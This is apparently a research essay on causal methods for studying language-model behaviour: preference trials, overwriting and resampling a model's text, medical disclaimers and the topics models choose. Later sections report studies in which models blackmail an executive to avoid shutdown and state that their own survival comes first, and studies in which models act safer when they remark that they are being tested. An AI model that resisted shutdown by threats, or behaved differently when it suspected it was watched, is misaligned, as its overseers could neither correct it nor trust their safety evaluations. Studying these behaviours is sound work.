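A single correlation can also miss a curved relationship. Among the ten answers to a question, Su and colleagues mostly found the highest accuracy at the second to fourth shortest, so very short answers did slightly worse, as long ones did. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar peak in *To Think or Not to Think*, but only on questions that the model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions, partly because correctness can't correlate with anything if it hardly varies. Hassid and colleagues found that right answers were as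 long as wrong ones, or slightly longer, in the hardest third of a set of science questions.

### Comparing models

When each data point is a different model, training is no longer held constant. Two behaviours can then go together because some developers chose data or rewards that encourage both, or because both changed as models improved.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 medical questions, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. The 2024 models include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 2.5%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 57.2%, so that year's average depends heavily on which companies are in the sample.

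The share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer reportedly fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second number is hard to reconcile with the rates for individual models in the same paper. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% of those about chest X-rays and 26.0% of those about skin. A plain average over the four 2025 models is about 10%, which would make the drop about a half rather than nearly total.

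Sharma and colleagues also compared disclaimers with diagnostic accuracy across the image models. The correlation was −0.64, so more accurate models tended to add fewer disclaimers. It was strongest for mammograms (−0.70) and was not statistically significant for skin images or chest X-rays.

Newer models are generally more accurate and have fewer disclaimers, so release date alone could produce the correlation, as with Sober's sea levels and bread prices. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that models drop the disclaimer because they become more competent. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that release date correlates with accuracy at 0.8 and with disclaimers at −0.8, and that nothing else connects accuracy and disclaimers. The correlation between them would then be $0.8\times(-0.8)=-0.64$, the observed figure. Comparing models released in the same few months would help, but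 there were only about fifteen data points. About six were versions of OpenAI's models, which share data, methods and company policy, so the sample contains fewer than fifteen independent cases.

A correlation between models also doesn't imply one within any of them. GPT-4.5 added no disclaimers to its image answers, right or wrong, so the correlation doesn't exist within that model. To find out whether a model leaves out the disclaimer when its answer is likely to be right, a researcher would have to compare many answers from that model. Sharma and colleagues suggest a study of this kind, using the model's confidence. They also note that developers don't publish how their safety features work, so it is hard to attribute the decline to a particular design change. Comparing versions of one model from successive stages of training partly avoids this problem.

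The size of the trend also depends on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model isn't a medical professional, and excluded advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) counted that advice, and found that 97% of 908 replies collected from four models in July 2025 told the patient to consult a professional. Developers may have replaced explicit disclaimers with this kind of advice. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o added disclaimers to 96.9% of its answers, whereas none of the GPT-4o versions that Sharma and colleagues tested on mammograms did so in more than 12%.

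Behaviour also varies between prompts. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions about back pain but only 28% of answers that involved images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 100% to zero. A comparison that gave some models text questions and others images would confuse differences between prompts with differences between models.

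Pooling models can also weaken a correlation. Reis and colleagues compared the length of each reply with a score for how strongly it urged caution or referral. The correlations within the four models ranged from −0.02 to −0.20, and the correlation in the pooled data was −0.04. Grok 3's replies averaged 785 words and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 215, and this difference in typical length probably obscured the weak correlation within each model.

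### Correlations that come from measurement

Some correlations come from the scoring and appear at all three levels. The simplest case is a judge that scores both behaviours in one output, because its first score can affect its second, as with GPT-4's ratings of news summaries. Scoring each behaviour in a separate call reduces that problem, but it doesn't help when the labels overlap in meaning.

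Suppose, in another invented table, that 36% of texts have a disclaimer whatever their topic (144 of 400 texts on minds and 216 of 600 others). A gardening essay may contain the sentence "As an AI, I have no experience of gardens", and the judge may therefore label the essay as being about minds. If the judge mislabels a quarter of the 216 texts this way, 54 texts move into the wrong row, and disclaimers now appear in 198 of 454 texts labelled "on minds" (44%) and 162 of 546 others (30%). The judge's errors create this entire 14-point gap. Deleting the disclaimers before scoring the topic would prevent it.

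A length limit can also create a correlation between length and error. Su and colleagues stopped every answer at about 8,000 tokens, so an answer that reached the limit before giving a result was wrong because it was long. Hassid and colleagues left out unfinished answers and still found that shorter answers were more accurate, so the limit can't be the only cause of the correlation.

A finding can depend on which model judges the answers. When Wang and Reid had a second model decide which answers followed the same plan, the estimated effect of length for models without special reasoning training went from +0.4 to −2.4 percentage points. In another experiment, they rewrote answers in a concise and a wordy version and kept only the pairs that passed a check for equivalent content. One of their two checks used the relative length of the versions as an input, and it gave estimates three to four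 times as large as the other check did. A filter that depends on the behaviour under study can distort the result.

In the earlier example, dropping the texts with neither behaviour changed the gap from plus 40 points to minus 40. This is an example of Berkson's paradox, which Joseph Berkson described in 1946 using hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must have had some other reason to be admitted, so other diseases look more common among patients without diabetes, even if the diseases are unrelated in the population.

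The same filter can create a gap between two unrelated behaviours. Suppose a model writes about minds in 20% of its rollouts and adds a disclaimer in 20%, independently. Of 1,000 transcripts, 40 have both behaviours, 160 have only the topic, 160 have only the disclaimer and 640 have neither. A researcher who searches for "interesting" transcripts keeps the 360 with at least one. Among those on minds, 40 of 200 have a disclaimer, or 20%. Among the rest, all 160 have one, or 100%, because a transcript without the topic was kept only if it had a disclaimer. The gap is now minus 80 points, and phi is −0.8.

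Collections of transcripts that users found striking enough to share probably have a milder form of this problem. If the researcher had kept 64 of the 640 transcripts with neither behaviour, disclaimers would appear in 160 of the 224 transcripts without the topic, or 71%, still far above the original 20%. Anyone who knew that one in ten had been kept could recover the original table by counting each of those 64 transcripts ten times, but this correction is impossible when none of the 640 are kept.

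## Self-selection and the difference between choosing and being assigned

In the last few examples, a researcher's filter distorted the table. A model that picks its own topic also sorts its texts into groups, and those groups may differ in ways that the topic did not cause. Social scientists have the same problem with volunteers.

Students who sign up for an exam preparation course may get better marks than other students even if the course is useless, because keen students are more likely to sign up. Statisticians call this self-selection, and much of the theory comes from economics. In 1951 Andrew Roy described workers who choose the occupation in which they would earn more, and who differ in how much they would gain from the choice as well as in where they start. James Heckman later developed statistical corrections for data in which people have made such choices. *Heterogeneous Treatment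 Effects in the Presence of Self-Selection* (2019) applies the point to social research in general, where people may choose a treatment because of the effect they expect from it. For example, the course might help the students who sign up more than it would help others. *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term* (List, 2026) shows that signing up for an experiment creates a bias of the same mathematical form as choosing a treatment, so even a well-randomised trial can mislead about people who would never have volunteered for it.

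With a language model, rollouts take the place of people. Self-selection means that the model's own disposition leads it into one of the conditions being compared, which can be a topic, a task or a tool. Suppose a model searches the web mostly when its reasoning is full of doubts. Its answers with a search may then be wrong more often than its answers without one, even if every search helps.

When the prompt is fixed, a disposition can affect which topic the model chooses only through text earlier in the rollout, such as the opening sentence or a passage of reasoning.

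### The preference trial

A standard experiment assigns everyone at random, which removes self-selection but also keeps researchers from seeing what people would have chosen. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, proposed keeping the random assignment and adding a group of people who choose for themselves. Medical researchers call studies that take account of such choices patient preference trials.

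Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019) give the fullest version in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*. Participants first state a preference, then answer some unrelated questions. The researchers randomly place each person in a group that chooses a treatment or a group that is randomly assigned one, and then measure everyone's outcome. In June 2014 they ran the design on 3,023 American adults, using clips from a left-leaning news programme, a right-leaning one and two entertainment shows. They wanted to know whether partisan news affects its usual audience differently from people who would rather watch a cookery programme. An ordinary trial would not show this difference because it averages over both kinds of viewer.

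In an invented example about the disclaimers, the researcher now offers just two topics, minds and gardens. The model chooses the topic in 1,000 rollouts, and a random draw assigns it in another 1,000. When the model chooses, it picks minds 40% of the time, and disclaimers appear in 60% of the texts on minds and 20% of those on gardens. When the draw assigns the topic, the rates are 45% and 30%.

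The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 15. To see where the other 25 went, divide the assigned rollouts into those in which the model would have chosen minds and those in which it would have chosen gardens. Nobody can tell which is which, but since a random draw formed the two arms, the proportions should again be 40% and 60%. Rollouts that would have chosen minds and got minds should have disclaimers 60% of the time, as they did in the choosing arm. Let $x$ be the rate for those that got minds but would have chosen gardens, and $y$ the rate for those that got gardens but would have chosen minds. Then

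$$0.45=0.4\times0.60+0.6\,x\;\Rightarrow\;x=0.35,\qquad 0.30=0.4\,y+0.6\times0.20\;\Rightarrow\;y=0.45.$$

| | Disclaimers when writing about minds | Disclaimers when writing about gardens | Effect of the topic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Would choose minds (40%) | 60% | 45% (derived) | 15 points |
| Would choose gardens (60%) | 35% (derived) | 20% | 15 points |
| All assigned rollouts | 45% | 30% | 15 points |

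The observed gap compares the top-left cell with the bottom-right one of the four, so it mixes a change of topic with a change of rollouts. Write $K$ for the topic the model would choose (1 for minds, 0 for gardens), and $D_1$ and $D_0$ for whether a rollout would have a disclaimer if its text were about minds or about gardens. Adding and subtracting the derived 45% gives

$$\underbrace{P(D_1\mid K{=}1)-P(D_0\mid K{=}0)}_{60-20\,=\,40}=\underbrace{P(D_1\mid K{=}1)-P(D_0\mid K{=}1)}_{60-45\,=\,15}+\underbrace{P(D_0\mid K{=}1)-P(D_0\mid K{=}0)}_{45-20\,=\,25}.$$

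The 15 points are due to influence, meaning the effect of the topic on rollouts where the model chose it. The 25 points are due to selection, because rollouts where the model was inclined to write about minds would have contained more disclaimers even if the essays had been about gardens.

The 15 points can also be calculated more simply. Overall, 36% of the texts in the choosing arm have a disclaimer, against 30% of the texts with gardens assigned. The two sets differ only in that 40% of the first set are about minds. Those 40% account for the whole 6-point difference, so the effect on them must average $6/0.4=15$ points. Knox and colleagues derive this formula for any experiment with two options, and it matches the one Gaines and Kuklinski had published.

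Subtracting the assigned gap from the chosen one gives the right answer here only because the topic has the same effect on both kinds of rollout. Suppose the assigned rates had been 39% and 30%. Then $x$ would be 25% and $y$ still 45%, so the topic would add 15 points for rollouts that choose minds and 5 for the rest, an average of 9. Subtraction would put selection at 31 points, but the baseline difference is 25. The extra 6 points arise because the rollouts that choose minds are also the ones that respond most to the topic, a complication Roy identified.

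The estimates are noisy because the formula divides a small difference by the share of choosers. With 1,000 rollouts in each arm, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point estimate is about 12 points either way. Ten times as many rollouts would reduce it to about 4, which is practical with a model but seldom with people. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the documentation of a software package, applies the formulas to the ratings that Republicans in one experiment gave Barack Obama. The estimated effect was −9.5 points for people who would choose the treatment, with a standard error of 13.1, and −3.4 for the others, with a standard error of 7.1. A naive comparison gave +0.2. Selection may have been hiding an effect, but the standard errors are too large to be sure there was one.

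### What the calculation assumes

Two of the assumptions hold by design. The researcher has to assign rollouts to the arms at random, so that the same share in each would choose minds as the topic, and has to assign the topic at random too. The researcher can also start each rollout in a fresh conversation, so that none affects another, and use one judge with one cut-off to score everything.

The model must write about the topic it gets, and there must be only two topics. With three, a rollout that would not have chosen minds might have chosen either of the others, and the data cannot determine all the unknowns in the equations. Knox and colleagues show that the experiment then yields only a range for each effect, unless the researcher treats stated preferences as actual choices. The invented trial uses gardens as the alternative to minds because "anything else" would include hundreds of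 topics.

The hardest assumption to defend is that a topic has the same effect whether the model chose it or received it. Knox and colleagues call this the absence of a design effect. It is doubtful for a language model because the only ordinary way to assign a topic is to change the prompt. "Write about minds" may look like a request for information, and the model may answer such requests more cautiously. Suppose that being given an assignment adds 5 points to the disclaimer rate for either topic, making it 50% for minds and 35% for gardens. The estimated average effect of the topic is still 15 points, because the added 5 points cancel. But the estimated effect on rollouts that choose minds becomes $(36-35)/0.4=2.5$ points, and the researcher will wrongly put selection at 37.5 points.

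Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, found an effect of this type in GPT-4o. They had it write 600 essays for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to ignore the essay and rate him. For half the essays, they told the model which side to take. For the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one side would be more useful to them. On a standardised scale, ratings after favourable essays averaged 0.85 when the side was assigned and 1.24 when the model nominally had a choice. After hostile essays, the averages were −0.91 and −1.08. The gap between the two kinds of essay was therefore about a third larger with the nominal choice, and differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain the increase.

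Researchers disagree about what this result shows about GPT-4o. Lehr and colleagues read it as a functional analogue of human selfhood. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object that every effect in a language model comes from the text in its context, so a self isn't needed to explain an effect of the word "choose". In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they had claimed only mimicry, and they offer new data. A preference trial doesn't depend on who is right, because in either case the same kind of essay had different consequences depending on how the model came to write it. However, the outcome was a rating, and the offer of choice was weighted so heavily towards one option that we can't use the experiment to measure how much selection a model's real choices produce.

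### Overwriting the choice

Someone who has chosen the cookery programme can't be sent back to the moment of choosing and shown the news instead, but a researcher can do something close to this with a language model, because the model's state at any point in an answer is fixed by its weights and the text so far. The researcher can therefore measure the derived cells in the table instead of inferring them.

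Given the free-choice prompt, the model writes whatever opening or reasoning it likes, up to a line that names its topic. The researcher saves the text before that line and makes two copies, adding "Minds" to one and "Gardens" to the other. One topic matches the model's own choice. The researcher then samples new continuations from both copies and counts how many contain disclaimers. In the invented example, when the model had originally chosen minds, disclaimers would appear in 60% of continuations about minds and 45% of those about gardens. When it had chosen gardens, they would appear in 35% of continuations about minds and 20% of those about gardens.

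This method has several advantages over the preference trial. The prompt and opening are the same under both topics, so any tendency the opening expressed is present in both. Continuations from the model's own choice should reproduce the original 60% and 20%, so they also serve as a check on the procedure. The method is also more precise. With 1,000 beginnings and one alternative continuation for each, the margin of error on the 15 points falls from about 12 points to about 7, using the same total of 2,000 texts.

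An experimenter can also measure how strongly the model leaned towards an option. People in a preference trial either choose an option or don't. *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025) proposes a design for estimating how the effect of a political message varies with people's propensity to engage with it. With an open-weight model, a researcher can read the probability of "Minds" at the point of choice directly, sort the beginnings by that probability, and check whether the baseline rate of disclaimers rises with it, as selection implies.

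Overwriting the topic measures something slightly different from assigning it in the prompt. A topic assigned in the prompt can lead to disclaimers by making the opening more reflective, which can't happen if the topic is swapped after the opening. A developer who plans to assign the model's topics needs the result from prompting, while overwriting is better for finding out whether writing about minds itself causes disclaimers. The two results could differ considerably and both be correct.

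### Refusals and leftover reasoning

Models sometimes refuse an assigned task. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) looked for models that would fill in a questionnaire about their own wellbeing, and most of the commercial models they queried declined 80 to 100% of the time. They went on with three Claude models and one open-weight model. Refusals on that scale would end a preference trial, but a lower rate can do more damage because it is easy to overlook. Suppose that half of the rollouts that would have chosen gardens refuse to write about minds, and the researcher deletes them. The remaining texts on minds come disproportionately from rollouts that would have chosen that topic, and their disclaimer rate rises from 45% to 49%. The deletion reintroduces self-selection into the arm that was meant to exclude it. Counting refusals as ordinary texts is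 no better, since "As an AI, I can't..." may well be counted as a disclaimer. It is safest to keep every rollout in its randomly assigned group and report refusals as a separate outcome.

Overwriting has a different weakness, which is that it can make the text contradict itself. This happens if the model has just spent three paragraphs reasoning its way to minds as a topic and the next line reads "Gardens". The model might then write about gardens, drift back to minds, or comment on the mismatch. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tests for reactions like these by replacing every occurrence of one word in a model's own reply with an unrelated word and letting the model continue. Judges record whether the model remarks on the odd word, still gives the correct answer, or becomes incoherent, and whether it states outright that someone made a substitution. The same four labels would suit an overwritten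 topic. Continuations that mention the change or ignore the new topic should stay in the count, for the same reason that refusals should.

Who appears to have made the choice may also matter. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer when it sees that answer as its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, this tendency disappeared, and the model changed its mind about as often with the answer in view (33.2% of the time) as with it hidden (31.3%). If someone overwrites the topic in a model's own text, the new topic looks like the model's own decision, unlike a topic given in an instruction.

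*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) uses a milder intervention. The researchers let 15 models choose between two responses, leave the choice in the conversation, and tell each model in the next turn that it preferred the other one. In a control condition, they report the choice correctly. A topic experiment could use the same control, because reminding a model of its topic might itself change what it writes. Telling the model that it chose a different topic would still contradict the real choice, which remains visible in the conversation.

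One way around the contradiction is to use only beginnings after which the model could plausibly have chosen either topic. *Social Priors* (2026), which studies how descriptions of users affect models, measures a model's choice between two tasks by the probabilities of the letters A and B in its first token, and runs each pair in both orders. Measuring the probabilities at the topic line in the same way would identify these open beginnings. If the model gave minds a probability of 55%, for example, it would often have written "Gardens" itself. The result would apply only to open beginnings, however. Knox and colleagues make a similar criticism of medical trials that randomise only patients with no preference, because such trials provide little information about patients who do have one. I would be inclined to report the results for open beginnings first and the rest separately, and to worry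 if the two disagreed.

### What models choose when left free

A preference trial has to measure what the model picks when nobody tells it what to write. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models from ten providers to write about anything they wanted, 20 times each. A labelling model described 336 of the 400 essays (84%) as "contemplative". The next most common tones were "whimsical" (19 essays) and "lyrical" (17). The most common themes were memory (38 essays) and attention (28), followed by subjects such as silence, stillness and imperfection. The essays were more alike in tone than in subject, since even memory accounted for under a tenth of them. The models' choices were also less alike when they had a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run Conway's Game of Life, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy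 news.

Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the free essays to 20 questions that might have prompted them, and paired these with real questions from the website Quora. The model had to name the question it preferred and then answer it. Nearly every model preferred the reconstructed questions, which the paper calls "leisure" questions, to any category of real ones. Style may explain part of this, since the models also preferred well-written questions and another model had written the leisure ones. Llama 3.3 70B chose whichever question came first so often that the researchers had to estimate that bias and remove it. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) also has models carry out the task they pick, and finds that their choices agree with the motivation they report in separate sessions.

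These experiments are usually called "forced choice", a name that makes them easy to confuse with assignment. The model has to choose, but it can choose either option and never has to answer the question it turned down.

Models differ in the topics they choose, particularly without a chat format. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts from 16 open-weight models, starting each from a neutral fragment such as "Actually,". OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama models favoured literature, at 9.1%, and DeepSeek models wrote about religion more than the other families did, at 4.6%. With the usual markers for user and assistant turns, the models often asked what the user wanted. Kwon and Zou note that GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law, yet does not necessarily do worse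 than the others on legal tests. A model can handle a topic well when assigned it, even if it seldom chooses that topic.

Small changes in the invitation also change the choice. Tagliabue and Dung sent three Claude models three versions of an open invitation, 100 times each, and extracted keywords from the replies. "Consciousness" came up 25 times when they invited Claude Sonnet 4 to talk about anything it liked, and 80 times when they asked what it would *most* like to talk about. People's choices can shift in a similar way. In *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?*, Leeper (2016) told some Americans that a renewable energy law would affect them personally and others that it probably wouldn't. In the first group, 88% chose to read an argument that matched their earlier opinion, compared with 63% in the second. So "would choose minds" describes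 a rollout under one prompt, and both the 40% and the 25 points of selection could change with the wording.

Tagliabue and Dung also let the Claude models move freely among four virtual rooms of letters, one of which held letters on each model's favourite topics. Sonnet 4 took 54.7% of its letters from that room, while Sonnet 3.7 took 26%, about what chance would give. When the researchers paid the models most for entering a room of hostile letters, Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 letters there and 2.5 in its favourite room. Payments like these shift a model's choices without fully determining them, so a researcher could randomise them to learn about the effect of a topic. But this would work only if the payment affected the writing solely through the topic, and here it plainly did not, since Claude Opus 4 filled its diary with remarks about the coins.

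Wang and colleagues, Kwon and Zou, and Tagliabue and Dung did not assign topics for comparison, so their studies correspond only to the choosing arm. Wang and colleagues labelled each essay for whether the writer refers to itself as an AI, but they don't report how often that happened or whether it went with particular themes. A table of self-reference by theme, compiled from the transcripts, would supply only the equivalent of the 60% and the 20%. The equivalent of the 45% and the 30% would require new essays on assigned topics. These would not cost much, since all the model calls in *AI Revealed Preferences* came to about $800.

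## Whether earlier text changes later text

A researcher can test whether the topic influences the disclaimer by overwriting the topic line. In the other version of the invented example, the disclaimer comes first and may lead the model to write about minds. To test that, the researcher has to add or remove disclaimers and see what the model writes next.

### Four ways to intervene

The simplest way to test whether earlier text changes later text is to insert a sentence and let the model continue. The researcher takes texts without a disclaimer, cuts each one after its first sentence, and adds "As an AI, I have no experiences of my own" before the model continues. Any interruption might change the rest of the text, so a second set of copies gets an unrelated sentence at the same point, such as "I'll keep this fairly short". Suppose 25% of the original texts were about minds, and the share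 is 30% with the unrelated sentence and 45% with the disclaimer. Of the 20-point rise with the disclaimer, 5 points come from interrupting the text and 15 from the disclaimer itself.

Removal starts with texts that contain a disclaimer. The researcher cuts each text just before the disclaimer and samples new continuations until one has no disclaimer. As a control, the researcher also cuts each text just after the disclaimer and samples a new continuation from there. The original texts are a poor control if they were chosen for how they ended. For example, if every text in the collection is about minds, some new continuations will move to other topics regardless of which sentence was removed.

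Redrawing continuations until one lacks the disclaimer can itself create a difference in topic. Suppose the disclaimer has no effect on the topic, and half of the new continuations turn reflective. Of the reflective ones, 80% bring the disclaimer back and, independently, 70% are about minds. Of the others, 20% bring it back and 30% are about minds. Overall, half of the continuations are about minds. But those without a disclaimer are mostly unreflective, and only 38% of them are about minds, so the researcher would wrongly infer a 12-point effect. Keeping the text up to the point where the disclaimer returns, and redrawing only from there, reduces this bias because a continuation that has already turned reflective stays reflective.

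A third design uses the same two cuts, just before and just after the sentence, but keeps every continuation. Its weakness is that the model may write the disclaimer again after the earlier cut. Let $a$ be the share of texts about minds when the disclaimer is there, $b$ the share when it isn't, and $r$ the share of continuations from the earlier cut in which it returns. The difference between the two cuts is

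$$a-\big[ra+(1-r)b\big]=(1-r)(a-b).$$

If the disclaimer returns half the time, a true effect of 20 points will look like 10. Dividing the 10 by $1-r$, where $r$ is the fraction of texts in which the disclaimer returns, gives the true 20. This assumes that a returning disclaimer has the same effect as the original and that the texts in which it returns are otherwise like the rest.

Macar and colleagues used before-and-after sampling to study how a small model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether a job applicant should get an interview. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect on the decision. Reasoning that contained it ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but the reasoning before it had already made a rejection nearly certain. Remarks that the applicant was overqualified did lower the chance of an interview.

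The fourth design varies the order of the two behaviours. The researcher asks the model to put any remark about itself in the first line in half of the runs, and in the last line in the other half. A last line can't affect the text above it. If disclaimers lead the model to write about minds and nothing else links the two, the 42-point gap between texts with and without a disclaimer should disappear when the disclaimer comes last. The gap should remain if a reflective manner causes both behaviours or if the topic leads to the disclaimer, so the researcher would need one of the other designs to tell these two explanations apart.

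Asking the model to put its disclaimer last instead of first might itself change what the model writes about. The test therefore needs a control, which could be a similar instruction about something neutral, such as whether to put the title first or last. The test fails if the model drafts the disclaimer in its reasoning, because the disclaimer then still comes before the rest of the text.

### Why a model's own sentences make better treatments

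Researchers often write the inserted sentence themselves. Such a sentence, like an overwritten topic, may clash with the text before it, and the model may then correct or ignore it. Either reaction is weak evidence of how the sentence affects later text when the model writes it unprompted.

Macar and colleagues call an intervention "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have written the new text given the text before it, and "off-policy" otherwise. They compared the two kinds in scenarios where models resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, using sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or mentions of consequences. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model or a different run of the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled candidates from the model at the point of intervention and kept those with the intended meaning.

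The off-policy sentences had effects close to zero, while the on-policy ones had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. In the blackmail runs, about a quarter of the off-policy sentences didn't change even the reasoning right next to them, compared with 11% of the on-policy ones.

Some of that advantage may come from the content of the sentences. A handwritten expression of doubt has to suit many texts, whereas one the model wrote for a particular text can mention the people and risks in it. The on-policy treatment is therefore doubt about a particular plan, for a particular reason, rather than doubt in general. It is still the right treatment for studying the effects of the model's own doubts.

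Models can also detect that someone has tampered with their text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9 to 35% of inserted answers that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. It also reports that models often returned to their usual answer without saying that anything was wrong. They did so mainly because the inserted answer conflicted with their preferences, so inserting a sentence can make it look less influential than it is, even if its style matches the model's perfectly.

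### Stated self-preservation and blackmail

In the blackmail scenario, a model handling a company's email reads that an executive who is having an affair will shut it down at five o'clock. Some models threaten to reveal the affair, and their reasoning may include a line such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". It's natural to conclude that a wish to survive led to the threat.

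Macar and colleagues tested whether earlier text changes later text in four open-weight models. For each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail and drew 100 new continuations for every sentence. A deleted idea often came back a few lines later, so they also measured "resilience", the number of interventions needed before a sentence's content stayed out of the text. Statements of self-preservation were the least resilient in all four models and disappeared after about one to four interventions.

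They then compared the outcomes of texts in which the content never returned with the outcomes when the sentence was present. Each outcome fell into one of six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. If $P$ gives the probabilities of the categories without the content and $Q$ the probabilities with it, the measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

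which is zero when the two distributions are the same. For self-preservation it was about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, each equally likely to begin with, that would be a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, mattered more. When Macar and colleagues replaced each sentence once and let its content return, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important, so the extra work of keeping the content out did change the picture.

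The result counts against influence as the explanation for why talk of survival goes together with blackmail. It's more likely that the situation, or reasoning the model had already written, led to both. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding, since a motive could operate inside the model without appearing in words. They also studied only one blackmail scenario. They kept only texts in which the removed content did not reappear, so selection may have affected the result, though it would more easily create an effect than hide one.

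Another of their experiments shows that testing sentences one at a time can miss their combined influence. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. From the reasoning on 40 questions, they chose examples in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the first few sentences of that reasoning to a copy of the question without the hint and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more sentences, and the rise was usually gradual rather than due to any single sentence.

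### Remarks about being tested, and safer answers

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be taking a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. Rollouts with such remarks tend to be safer. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) studied them in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a project of the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that they found such remarks in about 3 to 6% of rollouts, and that models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those rollouts than in the others.

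If a model's remark that it is being tested causes it to refuse, then it may be less safe in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. But a crudely worded request for a bomb recipe might cause both the remark and the refusal, and then the correlation is no reason to distrust the test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* therefore compares rollouts on the same question. Figures from Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, show how much this can matter. On 55 harmful requests, Qwen3-32B refused 79.8% of the time when it wrote that someone was testing its safety and 34.7% when it didn't mention a test. Giving each request equal weight changes these averages to 73.6% and 38.8%, which narrows the gap from 45 points to 35.

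Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) ran the broadest causal study. They tested eight open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on four benchmarks of 500 items each. The first measured how harmful a model's answers were, from 0 to 4, and the second offered choices in which misaligned behaviour would be useful to the model. The third consisted of moral dilemmas and the fourth of political statements, on which a model could lean left, lean right or not commit itself.

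In the first of three designs, they ran each prompt ten times and compared rollouts that mentioned a test with rollouts that didn't. In the second, they inserted a remark about evaluation into reasoning that had none, either at the start or about a third of the way through. As a control, they inserted a remark about the model's own thinking that had nothing to do with evaluation. In the third, they cut the reasoning just before the first remark about a test and resampled until the model finished without one. As a control, they resampled from just after the remark.

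| Comparison | Largest shift, all models pooled |
|---|---|
| Rollouts with and without a spontaneous remark | 3.7 points, omega at most 0.31, mainly on safety |
| Remark inserted a third of the way in | omega at most 0.06 on all four benchmarks |
| Remark inserted at the very start | 11.3 points towards noncommittal political answers, omega 0.27 |
| Remark removed | omega at most 0.12 |

Cohen's omega measures how far apart two sets of answers are, and by convention 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. It gives extra weight to changes in rare answers, so a shift of a few points can produce a sizeable omega. Scores on the misalignment benchmark barely changed in any design or model.

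Position made the biggest difference. The remark that moved political answers by 11.3 points at the start had an omega of just 0.01 when placed a third of the way into the reasoning. Knecht and colleagues infer that models settle on an answer early and that a later remark about testing reflects the answer more than it causes it. Alternatively, a remark may have less effect once the reasoning contains several paragraphs of other considerations. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could cut the reasoning just before the remark and make the model answer at once. If the model already refuses as often as it does after the remark, the answer was settled before the remark appeared.

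Two details could make the effects look smaller than they are. In the first design, Knecht and colleagues took a majority vote among the rollouts of each kind for each prompt, so a rise in refusals from 60% to 90% would count as no change. In the removal design, they allowed 20 attempts, and the model was often still writing about evaluation after the last one. Those cases can't be used for comparison, and they may be the ones in which the idea of a test mattered most.

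The pooled averages also hide differences between models. Qwen3-32B produced most of the change on the safety benchmark, while the other models stayed below an omega of 0.08. GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning political answers, but other models that moved became noncommittal, and these shifts partly cancelled out.

### The case for a real effect

Aranguri and Bloom reached a different conclusion about one of the same models, Kimi K2.5. According to Aranguri's summary in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, they found that sentences about being tested cause the model to refuse more often on FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards. Their evidence includes samples from just before and just after such sentences.

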